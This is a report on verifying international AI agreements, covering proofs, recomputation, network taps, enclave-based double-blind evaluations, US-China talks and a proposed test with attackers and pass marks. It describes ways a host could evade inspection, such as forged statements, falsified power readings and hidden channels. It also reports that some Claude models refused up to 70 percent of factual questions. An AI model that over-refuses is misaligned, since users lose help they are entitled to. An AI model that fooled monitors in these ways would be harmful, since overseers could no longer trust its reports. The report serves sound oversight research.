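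Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematically related to the warhead methods, need no sealed room because the inspector's equipment never touches the host's data. The host computes a proof that a model it has committed to produced a given answer, and the inspector checks the proof. But these proofs take a long time to compute. According to Karvonen and colleagues, proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model one token at a time would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments.

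Cankaya reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same system, zkLLM. One proof can cover all the tokens of a finished answer, and a proof for a text of about 2,000 tokens took 803 seconds on a single chip. At that rate, a chip can make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of a fleet of 200,000, can make about 11,000. If all the proofs succeed, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers were false. For a model 100 times larger, each proof should take about ten times as much computation, if the trend reported for zkLLM continues that far.

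Cankaya's figures suggest that proofs are practical for checking samples, though the figures are extrapolations. The proofs use whole numbers, so they don't reproduce the chips' rounding, and the problem of tolerances returns unless the host computes in whole numbers too. Cankaya later called version 0.2 of the design outdated, having underestimated how soon proofs would become practical, and added that methods less invasive than network taps look promising.

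Recomputation is cheaper for now. Cankaya's paper on exact matching estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, would take about three server processors. Imitating the chips' rounding would multiply that by at least ten, but about 30 processors would still be a trivial expense for a government. If 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

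Sensors can measure a cluster's power use, heat or radio noise without reading its data. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used such readings and data on the chips' activity to judge whether the chips were training a model or answering requests. A host could disguise the pattern by adding pointless work, so sensors are more useful for identifying activity to investigate than for establishing what a cluster is doing.

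In a memory wipe, the inspector fills a machine's entire memory with random data, which leaves no room for a hidden model. The inspector then requests the contents of random locations and times the replies. If the host has kept 5 percent of the memory, 60 such requests have a 95 percent chance of hitting that part. A machine can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a slow reply suggests that the data is elsewhere. Cankaya knew of nobody who had yet shown that a timing device on the network can make this distinction between servers. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

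The other methods fail without human inspectors, who have to confirm that every cable runs through a tap and that nobody carries a disk out of the building. Inspectors learn almost nothing about a computation by standing next to the chips.

These methods work best together. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 researchers and others at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first version in which the host declares its workloads, and a restricted checking cluster and devices outside the chips verify them. The field is small but growing. In May 2026, another meeting, hosted by a computer security conference in the San Francisco area, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

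### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Several parts of this system have nuclear counterparts, and Cankaya cites warhead-measuring machines as precedents for the sealed room.

| AI check | Nuclear counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed computing room | Information barrier | The room needs powerful, complicated chips, while a barrier can use very simple ones |
| Commitment | Seal on a container | A seal helps keep an object in place, but the host can copy a committed file |
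| Network tap | Cable beside a nuclear test | The tap works for months or years, the cable for milliseconds |
| Random sample of records | Random choice among identical devices | The host may have billions of records and only ten devices |
| Memory wipe | Sweep of a room for hidden radiation sources | A sweep finds what is there, while a wipe destroys it |

Nuclear verification has no good counterpart to recomputation. An inspector can repeat a calculation as often as necessary, whereas a bomb can be detonated only once. The host's records also survive the check, while the machines at Los Alamos and Sarov discarded their secret measurements. Inspectors could therefore recheck old records with better software, so anyone cheating would have to anticipate methods not yet invented.

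The most important difference from nuclear inspection is that a leak would do more damage. If an information barrier failed, the inspector would learn something about a warhead's design but would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to use it. The sealed computing room has to contain the AI model itself, because the computers there must rerun it. A single leaked file can contain the whole model, which could be run the same day on any suitable chips.

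Even the verdicts can leak information. If the inspector's computer deliberately gives a wrong answer, the computers disagree and produce no verdict, and the inspector can use the missing verdict as a one-bit signal. A terabyte model is safe at that rate because it contains eight trillion bits, but 256 deliberate faults could reveal an encryption key. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many faults to allow before investigating. The limit would have to be low, but high enough to allow for accidental breakdowns.

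### Data centers the inspector doesn't know about

The methods described so far cover only buildings that the host has declared. This is the largest gap in the approach, and better taps or faster proofs would not narrow it. Suppose the host declares 200,000 chips but keeps another 5,000, of the kind in the sample claim, at an undeclared site. The inspector could make 3,000 checks a month, find no failures, and learn nothing about those 5,000 chips. In 90 days they could complete a run 160 times as large as the sample claim allows.

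Commitments could help a little. Modern processors carry unique identification numbers from the factory, and Cankaya has urged TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, to commit now to its records of these numbers, which would reveal nothing about them today. If governments later agreed to count chips, TSMC could disclose the records, and inspectors could use the commitment to check that no entries had been removed in the meantime. They could then compare the records with the chips each country had declared.

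The list would cover only one manufacturer's chips. It might show that 5,000 were missing, but not where they were, and the host could say it had scrapped them.

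## Trials of AI verification so far

No published trial has combined network taps, a sealed computing room and recomputation. Secure enclaves have come furthest outside the laboratory, because they were already on sale and the organizations in the first trials wanted to cooperate. However, the United States and China would have particular trouble trusting them.

### Stand-ins for secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. When outsiders test a company's model, they usually show the company their questions or the company gives them the model. The partners wanted to find out whether outsiders could test a model without either step.

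Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each organization put its asset, a model or a set of questions, on its own server. It also supplied a fake version in the same format.

2. A researcher wrote the test program using only the fakes.

3. Both organizations read the program and the rules for its use, then signed their approval.

4. An enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip, in Microsoft's cloud, produced a signed statement of the software it was running. Nvidia and Microsoft services checked the statement.

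5. The real model and questions traveled to the enclave over encrypted links. The program ran, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and erased the rest.

Writing, approving and running the program took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing the result took 71 seconds of that.

However, the partners had nothing secret to protect. Anthropic's model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public years earlier, and the institute's questions were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organizations' actual secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is therefore too generous when he describes the trial as running code on private data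 and thinks the approach could work at scale today.

The researcher could also see the model's entire architecture, which a company would normally hide. Five questions are too few to show much about accuracy, and the published account describes no attempt to break into the enclave. But the trial showed that two organizations could agree on a program and run it without exchanging files. OpenMined also worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, on a different kind of check. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes how outsiders tested a non-public training dataset without receiving it.

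### A private model and unseen questions

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen its test questions to a student who peeks at an exam. This problem would be worse under a treaty, because a host that knew the inspector's questions could train its model to pass the test.

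Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing, supplied questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, and its own staff judged them. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a local context.

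The programs were harder to protect than the data. In 2024 both sides could read all the code, but a company's code for running its model may be a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its program. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying numbers, and none that can send data out of the enclave.

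Google could not meet this standard in the trial because Gemini's software depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, although it could not inspect all the code that handled its questions.

AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against them. Google was the cloud company but also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the enclave's statement about its software. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they could not build an identical copy to compare with the one in use because the build requires private signing keys.

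The test therefore protected Google better than AVERI. Google's model stayed in Google's own cloud, while AVERI's questions were safe only if Google's systems worked as described. That may be reasonable in a commercial test, where Google has a reputation to lose and little to gain from stealing questions, but the United States and China would have far more to gain from cheating each other.

Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores, so outsiders can't tell how the model performed or whether it answered as it does in normal use. They also don't describe a check that the model in the enclave was the one Google serves to customers. An inspector would need such a check to confirm that the model in use is the one that was evaluated.

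The trial used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5 percent. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips, and the parties would have to protect the links between chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current enclaves are generally impractical for models of that size.

Institutions' acceptance of the system is further along than the technical evidence for it. A government institute trusted the system with its questions, and NIST, the American standards agency, has announced a collaboration that will use OpenMined's software to inform voluntary standards for AI evaluation.

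### Amodo's taps on a rack of chips

Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, England, is building equipment closer to what rivals would need, because it sits outside the chips and doesn't rely on their maker. Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' recomputation method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot covers inference, the work of answering requests, and tests roughly whether the declared model produced the answers that left the rack.

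In August 2026, Tom Milton wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Amodo, the firm he runs, was still building the pilot. By early December, Amodo had published no results for the complete system. The important results will be how often honest answers fail the check, how often false declarations pass, and whether the taps reveal anything beyond the agreed hashes.

Work on the separate parts is only slightly further along. Cankaya describes Amodo's memory-wipe experiments as early-stage. Amodo is also studying whether taps can work on the fastest fibers in an AI cluster, which carry 53 to 112 billion signals a second. A passive tap diverts some of the light in a fiber, leaving less for the receiver. If the links can't tolerate the loss, inspectors may have to rely on traffic entering and leaving the cluster. They would then lose a cheap way to sample what the chips send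 one another, and those samples would be especially useful for checking training.

No outside group has published a test of the pilot. Milton invited the AI Security Institute to review it and to try disguising training as inference, but neither Amodo nor the institute has reported that this happened. The laboratory experiments on exact recomputation don't substitute for such a test, because Cankaya ran them on rented cloud chips, with no taps and nobody trying to deceive the checker.

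Amodo also publishes a survey of the field. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the survey reports good progress on algorithms but finds that the security of the checking computers, the installation of taps and physical security are all behind schedule, and that nobody has begun adversarial testing of recomputation. Amodo benefits from a pessimistic assessment because it wants governments to fund more of this work, and Milton admits to "talking our own book." But Cankaya's list of missing parts supports the survey's findings. For example, nobody has built a hard-wired version of the device that would erase hidden signals from a cluster's traffic.

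### Lucid's test bed and its attackers

Lucid Computing, a startup, is putting its equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The servers will carry real work during the tests. Lucid wants to test three kinds of claim:

- **Where the chips are.** A separate circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and gives it an identity that inspectors can tie to a location.
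- **What the chips are doing.** The system compares a signed list of declared jobs with readings of power use and network activity.
- **Which model is loaded.** Enclaves in the processors sign a statement identifying the model.

The system keeps measurements of network traffic but not the traffic itself. This protects users' conversations but gives an inspector less to recheck than a tap that commits to the full contents. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation.

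Its best feature is that the institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the plan beforehand. Before testing begins, both agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures too. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge the enclaves' statements, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels and tamper with the hardware. Because the institute runs the building, its team has the physical access that a cheating host would have. This is a much harder test than an ordinary demonstration, in which the builder chooses what to show.

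Lucid's targets include detecting any unauthorized move of the chips and any network traffic above an approved level, and estimating computation from power use to within 10 percent on standard H100 tests. That estimate alone would not be accurate enough to check the sample claim about training, because a consistent 10 percent underestimate could hide the whole forbidden run. Random errors would largely cancel over a month, so a host would have to bias the estimate in one direction. The attacks on the power readings matter because they could create that bias.

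The project has 18 months to run and has published no results. Even if every attack fails, the test bed will leave large questions open. Lucid says the test bed is not a "treaty-grade verification stack" and can't check undeclared chips, and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. The most useful result might be a list of successful attacks, since a government could then avoid relying on the methods that failed.

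### Tests among partners and competitors

National AI safety institutes have tested models together since 2024. That November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, partly to learn how to make their results comparable. The American and British institutes also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

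This work has since become more intrusive. In October 2025, both companies reported working voluntarily with the British institute and its American counterpart to strengthen their models' safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work aims to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. According to Milton, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

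In the summer of 2025, the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in some factual accuracy tests, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

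The companies deserve credit for publishing unflattering findings about each other and themselves. But neither exercise checked a claim that the developer had a reason to falsify. The testers took the developer's word for which model they were testing, and nobody tried substituting a weaker copy to see whether the testers would notice. When testers use a company's ordinary interface, the company can also read their questions. These exercises compare ways of testing a model, which would help governments agree on a measure of capability, but they can't show whether a rival is hiding a stronger model. As in nuclear rehearsals among allies, much of the difficulty was absent because the participants were willing to cooperate.

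### How the trials compare

| Trial | Accuracy | Leakage | Practicability | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, UK institute and Anthropic, 2024 | Barely tested, with five questions | Public stand-ins, and no reported attack | Under half an hour on a joint call | Both organizations approved the code |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | No scores published | Real secrets, but the evaluators had to trust Google | Worked on one chip, with slow legal and code reviews | The partners accepted known gaps |
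| Amodo | No results yet | No results yet | Under construction | No published outside review |
| Lucid | Targets set, no results yet | Attacks planned | Planned for 16 chips doing real work | A government-funded institute agreed to host it |
| Joint testing by safety institutes | Compares methods for testing models | Relies mainly on agreements | Already in use | Allied governments and companies take part voluntarily |
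| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Compares methods for testing models | Relied on trust between the companies | Completed on public models | Both companies published results |

The most complete trials relied on enclaves or ordinary cooperation, while the projects that plan to test against determined attackers have no results yet. None of these efforts has measured how often a dishonest host would escape detection, the figure a treaty negotiator would most want.

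### No trial with the United States and China

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a trial in which American and Chinese teams checked each other's claims about AI. Joint papers, such as the one by Shih and colleagues, are the closest public equivalent. A secret trial is possible, though neither government has hinted at one.

The existing trials would not reassure the United States or China much. Harack thinks that enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if either government tried hard to break in. A successful test between Google and AVERI provides little evidence about that danger, because neither organization attacked the other with the resources of an intelligence agency.

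The field is also tiny. In August 2026 Milton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working on it full time, and that total spending on verification technology for international agreements had been less than £15 million. By comparison, the 1988 explosion in Nevada alone cost $25 million. Demand is growing faster than the field. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Milton wants Britain to bring governments, developers and researchers together to plan international verification experiments for 2027.

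## Planning an AI verification experiment between rivals

An experiment between the United States and China would need at least the permission of both governments, which have had few official contacts on AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to hold talks, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

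That November, the two leaders did agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the agreement took years of quiet "Track Two" talks, unofficial meetings of experts from both countries.

### Contacts in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed the US and Chinese governments shortly before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China then announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the US at first issued no matching statement.

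In September, when Xi visited the White House, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would be "by November 2026." China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the next exchange would be in November. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

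It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on November 10 that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. The leaders met on November 19, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. By early December neither government had publicly reported a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may be counting the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange.

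Nothing announced so far includes verification. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even a written version would be hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether a person or a program made a decision inside a military headquarters.

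In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. These staff could also organize an experiment. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results.

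If so, an experiment would have to begin unofficially. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told KPBS that Washington used this route to restart military talks after 2022. Officials tried out ideas in Track Two meetings, then negotiated them through formal channels.

### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons scientists have worked together before. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts between its three nuclear weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), who managed Sandia's China programs, describes the resulting exchanges in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. No government officials took part in the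 exchanges, but an American interagency group reviewed them. Each side contributed its own work, and no American money went to China.

The largest project was a demonstration of how to guard and account for nuclear material, planned for July 1998 in a vault outside Beijing. China provided the vault, the material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. This was close to a joint experiment, though its purpose was to improve each country's security at home rather than to check a claim.

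In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries study the seismic waves from ordinary mining blasts. Although this proposal looked more innocent, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined it, partly because the data might help outsiders work out the yields of past tests. That fear was reasonable, since the test data that the Americans and Soviets exchanged in 1988 had served this purpose. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that American scientists and intelligence staff who toured China's nuclear sites learned enough about the geology and depth of its test tunnels to estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

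American allegations of Chinese espionage led to the program's suspension. In 1998, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox began investigating two space companies accused of helping China's missile program, then turned to the weapons laboratories. On May 25, 1999, the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It also charged that the exchanges helped China target American weapons scientists. Beijing denied any theft and said ample information was available from open sources, the Arms Control Association reported.

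Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replies that everyone involved had recognized the risk from the start and taken steps to control it, none of which the committee discussed. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objects that the committee did not try to weigh losses against gains. The criminal case against Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, became the symbol of the affair. After an FBI investigation, prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling information but never charged him with espionage, and the case later collapsed.

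Di Capua worked at the Livermore laboratory and was defending his colleagues, but his complaint is fair. It also shows that the laboratories could list their precautions but had no measurement of how much the visits had revealed, so they could not answer an accusation with evidence. An AI experiment would eventually face the same accusation. It needs a record of everything each visitor saw and took away, which legislators on both sides can examine, and a test that measures leakage numerically.

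In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, called for nuclear security exchanges between the United States and China to resume with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). It would be sensible for rivals to begin AI verification experiments with less sensitive activities too.

### The proposals on offer

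Panda and McKeon make the most modest verification proposal, an exchange of verification experts. They argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, that AI and nuclear specialists talk to each other too little, and that technical work should start even when an agreement seems unlikely. The exchange would be cheap and could begin quickly. It would not measure anything, but it would be a good place to write the rules for an experiment that does.

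Shih and colleagues discuss research on verification methods that both countries could trust. They think finding arrangements that both sides will accept will require more research and testing, and the involvement of authorities and industry. Chinese scholars helped write the paper, which makes it a better starting point for a joint project than a plan from one side.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four risks in choosing a subject for rivals to study together. Joint work could make AI in general more powerful, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared equipment. They conclude that verification methods and written safety protocols are easier subjects than shared infrastructure or tests of what models can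 do. A method for measuring the computing used in a training run, for instance, probably doesn't help anyone build a better model. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the one by Shih and colleagues, so the two are not independent support for the same idea.

This ranking appears to conflict with the official agenda. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy institute, considers this one of the most valuable things the dialogue could produce. Both views can be right, because countries can share general advice on how to run a test without much risk, but detailed tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities themselves contain sensitive knowledge.

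The fullest plan comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. It proposes that an American consortium, led jointly by industry and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, build test clusters of AI chips and hold a contest. Each team would receive a small cluster, using less than a megawatt of power, and would sign mock agreements about its use. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one. Separately, American and Chinese officials would use the dialogue to discuss which verification methods they might use and where.

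IFP concedes that American government involvement could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more than their early support. Bucknall and colleagues lean towards involving both sides early, because equipment is more likely to win trust if both help design it from the lowest level up. The nuclear record supports them, since Chinese inspectors given a finished American system would be in the same position as the Russian visitors at Los Alamos. The contest is still the best available design for a first experiment, as long as Chinese teams join before the Americans settle on the equipment.

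*Proving the Negative*, a 2026 article by Mark Daley in War on the Rocks, gives another reason to start early: joint tests can establish common facts before negotiators harden their positions. Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI changes too fast for that pace, so Daley suggests short cycles of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

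### A first experiment, step by step

One workable design combines the contest with features of the nuclear experiments. The figures are illustrative.

1. Use a model that nobody needs to protect. Both teams can download the same open model and compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies match. A company's retired model would test secrecy more realistically, but the company would have to agree and a leak could do real damage. The British, Norwegian and American teams that tested warhead equipment likewise began with objects that held no secrets. If honest work fails its checks even when both sides know everything about the model, the teams should fix that before they add any secrets.

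2. Set up two clusters of 64 identical chips, so that each country hosts one and inspects the other. They could stand in the United States and China, like the two explosions of 1988, or in separate halls in a third country. A third country is easier for a first attempt because nobody has to admit foreign engineers to a working data center at home. But it leaves out part of the problem, since a host on its own soil also controls the power supply, the guards and the building. According to IFP, a modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The 16 servers, with eight chips each, would therefore cost several million dollars. The arrangement is in trouble if either government demands access to the other's hall that it refuses in its own.

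3. Agree on one claim. A simple one is that for six hours the 64 chips did nothing except answer requests with the declared model. At 40 percent of a full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, each cluster does about 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in that time. A planted violation could be a secret training run of 5.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 9.4 percent of the total, the same share as a forbidden run in the earlier example with 1,024 chips. A broader claim would be closer to a treaty but harder to score. IFP warns that some claims may be impossible to check even in principle, such as a promise to use reinforcement learning only to make models safer. To match the detailed definitions of the 1990 nuclear protocol, both teams could sort 50 described jobs into allowed and forbidden before any chip starts. If they disagree about more than one or two, the wording is too vague.

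4. Build the checking equipment to a common, published design. The alternative is for one side to supply it in duplicate, as the 1990 protocol required. Bucknall and colleagues describe another precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. For AI, the teams could build ten copies of each network tap and checking computer, draw one at random and dismantle the rest. Bucknall and colleagues would also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. A part that neither side can explain should stop the trial, and so should a device that someone left unguarded after the draw.

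5. Let a referee decide when the host cheats. Before each six-hour round, the referee privately tells the host team to follow the claim or break it, and the inspectors then give their verdict. The referee could be a research institute in a third country or a panel with members from both sides. In either case it should publish a digital fingerprint of the whole schedule in advance, to prove later that it changed nothing. The nuclear rehearsals had no such schedule, so nobody could say how often inspectors would make a mistake like the apparent false alarm in the French and German exercise. To find out whether the schedule has leaked, the inspectors can write down a guess before they see each round's data. If those guesses pick out the dishonest rounds better than chance, the results are worthless.

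6. Give each country an attack team with two jobs. It helps its own host to cheat, and it tries to extract secrets from the data its own inspectors collect. The Russian operators at Sarov, who tried to upset their own machine, had no reason to want it to fail. Prizes would supply that reason. IFP suggests that judges also consider attacks on paper that nobody will carry out, such as blackmailing an employee. It admits that a contest is very unlikely to match what the best government hackers would try against a real agreement. Both governments would also want to save their best tricks. If every attack fails, the organizers should therefore suspect that the attackers held back.

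7. Sign the publication rules before the first round. The two sides could publish everything, or publish the error rates and let a trusted panel keep the details of successful attacks. War on the Rocks recommends the second course for sensitive work, along with disclosed funding and independent repetition. A fixed date for a joint report would prevent a repeat of 1988, when Washington withheld the yields and the Soviet news agency ridiculed an American reading. Either side might withhold how an attack worked but never the fact that it succeeded. The rules have failed if one government starts releasing favorable rounds on its own.

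### Pass marks

Suppose each cluster runs 140 rounds back to back, which takes 35 days. The referee plants violations in 47 of those rounds and keeps the number secret.

| Test | What the referee counts | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Violations missed, out of 47 | No more than 1 | Inspectors catch at least 90 percent of violations like these |
| False alarms | Accusations in 93 honest rounds | No more than 1 | Inspectors accuse an honest host in less than 5 percent of rounds |
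| Leakage | Secrets guessed correctly, out of 140 | No more than 80 | Attackers do not guess much better than chance |

The first two conclusions hold with 95 percent confidence, if the rounds are independent. For detection, let *d* be the true chance of catching a violation. The chance of missing no more than one in 47 is

$$P = d^{47} + 47\,(1-d)\,d^{46}$$

If *d* is only 90 percent, the method passes about 4 percent of the time. The test is demanding, since even a method that catches 95 percent of violations passes less than a third of the time. In this design, if every false record fails its check, 31 random checks per round would catch a violation about 95 percent of the time. With 60 checks, detection rises to 99.7 percent and the method passes 99 times in 100.

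More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Sixty checks in each of 93 honest rounds make 5,580 checks, and almost all of them have to succeed if a single failure triggers an accusation. If rounding differences or broken parts caused one honest check in 1,000 to fail, the inspectors would make five or six false accusations and almost certainly miss their target. They could require two failures before accusing the host, but they would have to choose that rule beforehand and would catch somewhat less cheating.

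To test for leaks, the host needs to include a secret with a known answer in each round. For example, it could toss a coin to decide whether the model answers questions about chemistry or poetry. After all 140 rounds, the other country's attack team studies everything its inspectors received, adds whatever it can find elsewhere, and guesses each toss. The method fails if the team gets 81 or more right, which would happen by luck only about 4 percent of the time. If a leak let the team guess right 65 percent of the time, the test would catch it in about 97 cases out of 100. It would usually miss a leak that raised the team's accuracy to just 55 percent, so it can rule out a large leak but not a small one. The host could also store a marked file of random numbers in the cluster to stand in for a secret model. If the attackers recover any usable part of that file, the method fails regardless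 of the other results.

A government that feared a surprise more than a false accusation would choose different marks. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban could point to the chance that someone might muffle an explosion, as Daley notes in War on the Rocks. If the parties sign the marks in advance, opponents of an AI agreement will find it harder to present one missed violation as proof that verification can't work. Daley also wants warnings to arrive in time, because an inspector who finds a forbidden run after the host has copied the model can no longer prevent anything. The verdicts should therefore have a deadline, perhaps one day after each round.

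### Objections

A country that leads in AI may gain little from warning its rival. Daley, in War on the Rocks, thinks two countries will want to exchange warnings only if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A leader that expects a monopoly has no reason to let anyone monitor it. IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China and expects dangerous abilities to spread as training becomes cheaper. On that view, the lead gives the United States extra time but not permanent control. An experiment with an open model avoids the objection because it doesn't warn the rival of anything and requires only some money and engineers' time from the leader. The objection still applies to the agreement that might follow, since a government that believes it can win outright may refuse to sign even after a successful trial.

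Daley worries most that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Better analysis by AI helps the inspector catch cheating, but it also helps the inspector infer secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A host that fears what its data might reveal hands over less of it. The inspector is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the host more afraid.

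The loop is plausible, but its strength depends on the method. Going from 31 random checks to 60 greatly improves detection, while the inspector still receives only a verdict. Adding a power meter might improve detection less and also reveal the timing of the host's work. The parties can measure this by repeating the rounds with different amounts of data and scoring detection and leakage each time. They can't test what an analyst could learn from the same records in ten years with better AI, so they should delete whatever they don't need for the joint report.

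The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different danger in *AI Dialogue with China*. It supports talking to China but fears that talks will drift into limits that only one side honors. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge program. These cases are good warnings against signing an agreement that nobody can check, but they are a weaker argument against an experiment to find out whether anyone can check it, and the experiment itself would limit neither country's AI.

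The experiment could still provide cover for cheating. As with the chemical weapons experiment of 1989, a country could follow the rules on the equipment it had declared, here 64 chips, while hiding other work elsewhere. Neither government should treat a pass as evidence of the other's honesty. R Street also complains that China sent diplomats instead of engineers to the earlier talks, and that the United States has put its Treasury in charge. An experiment would at least correct this, because it would need engineers to run it.

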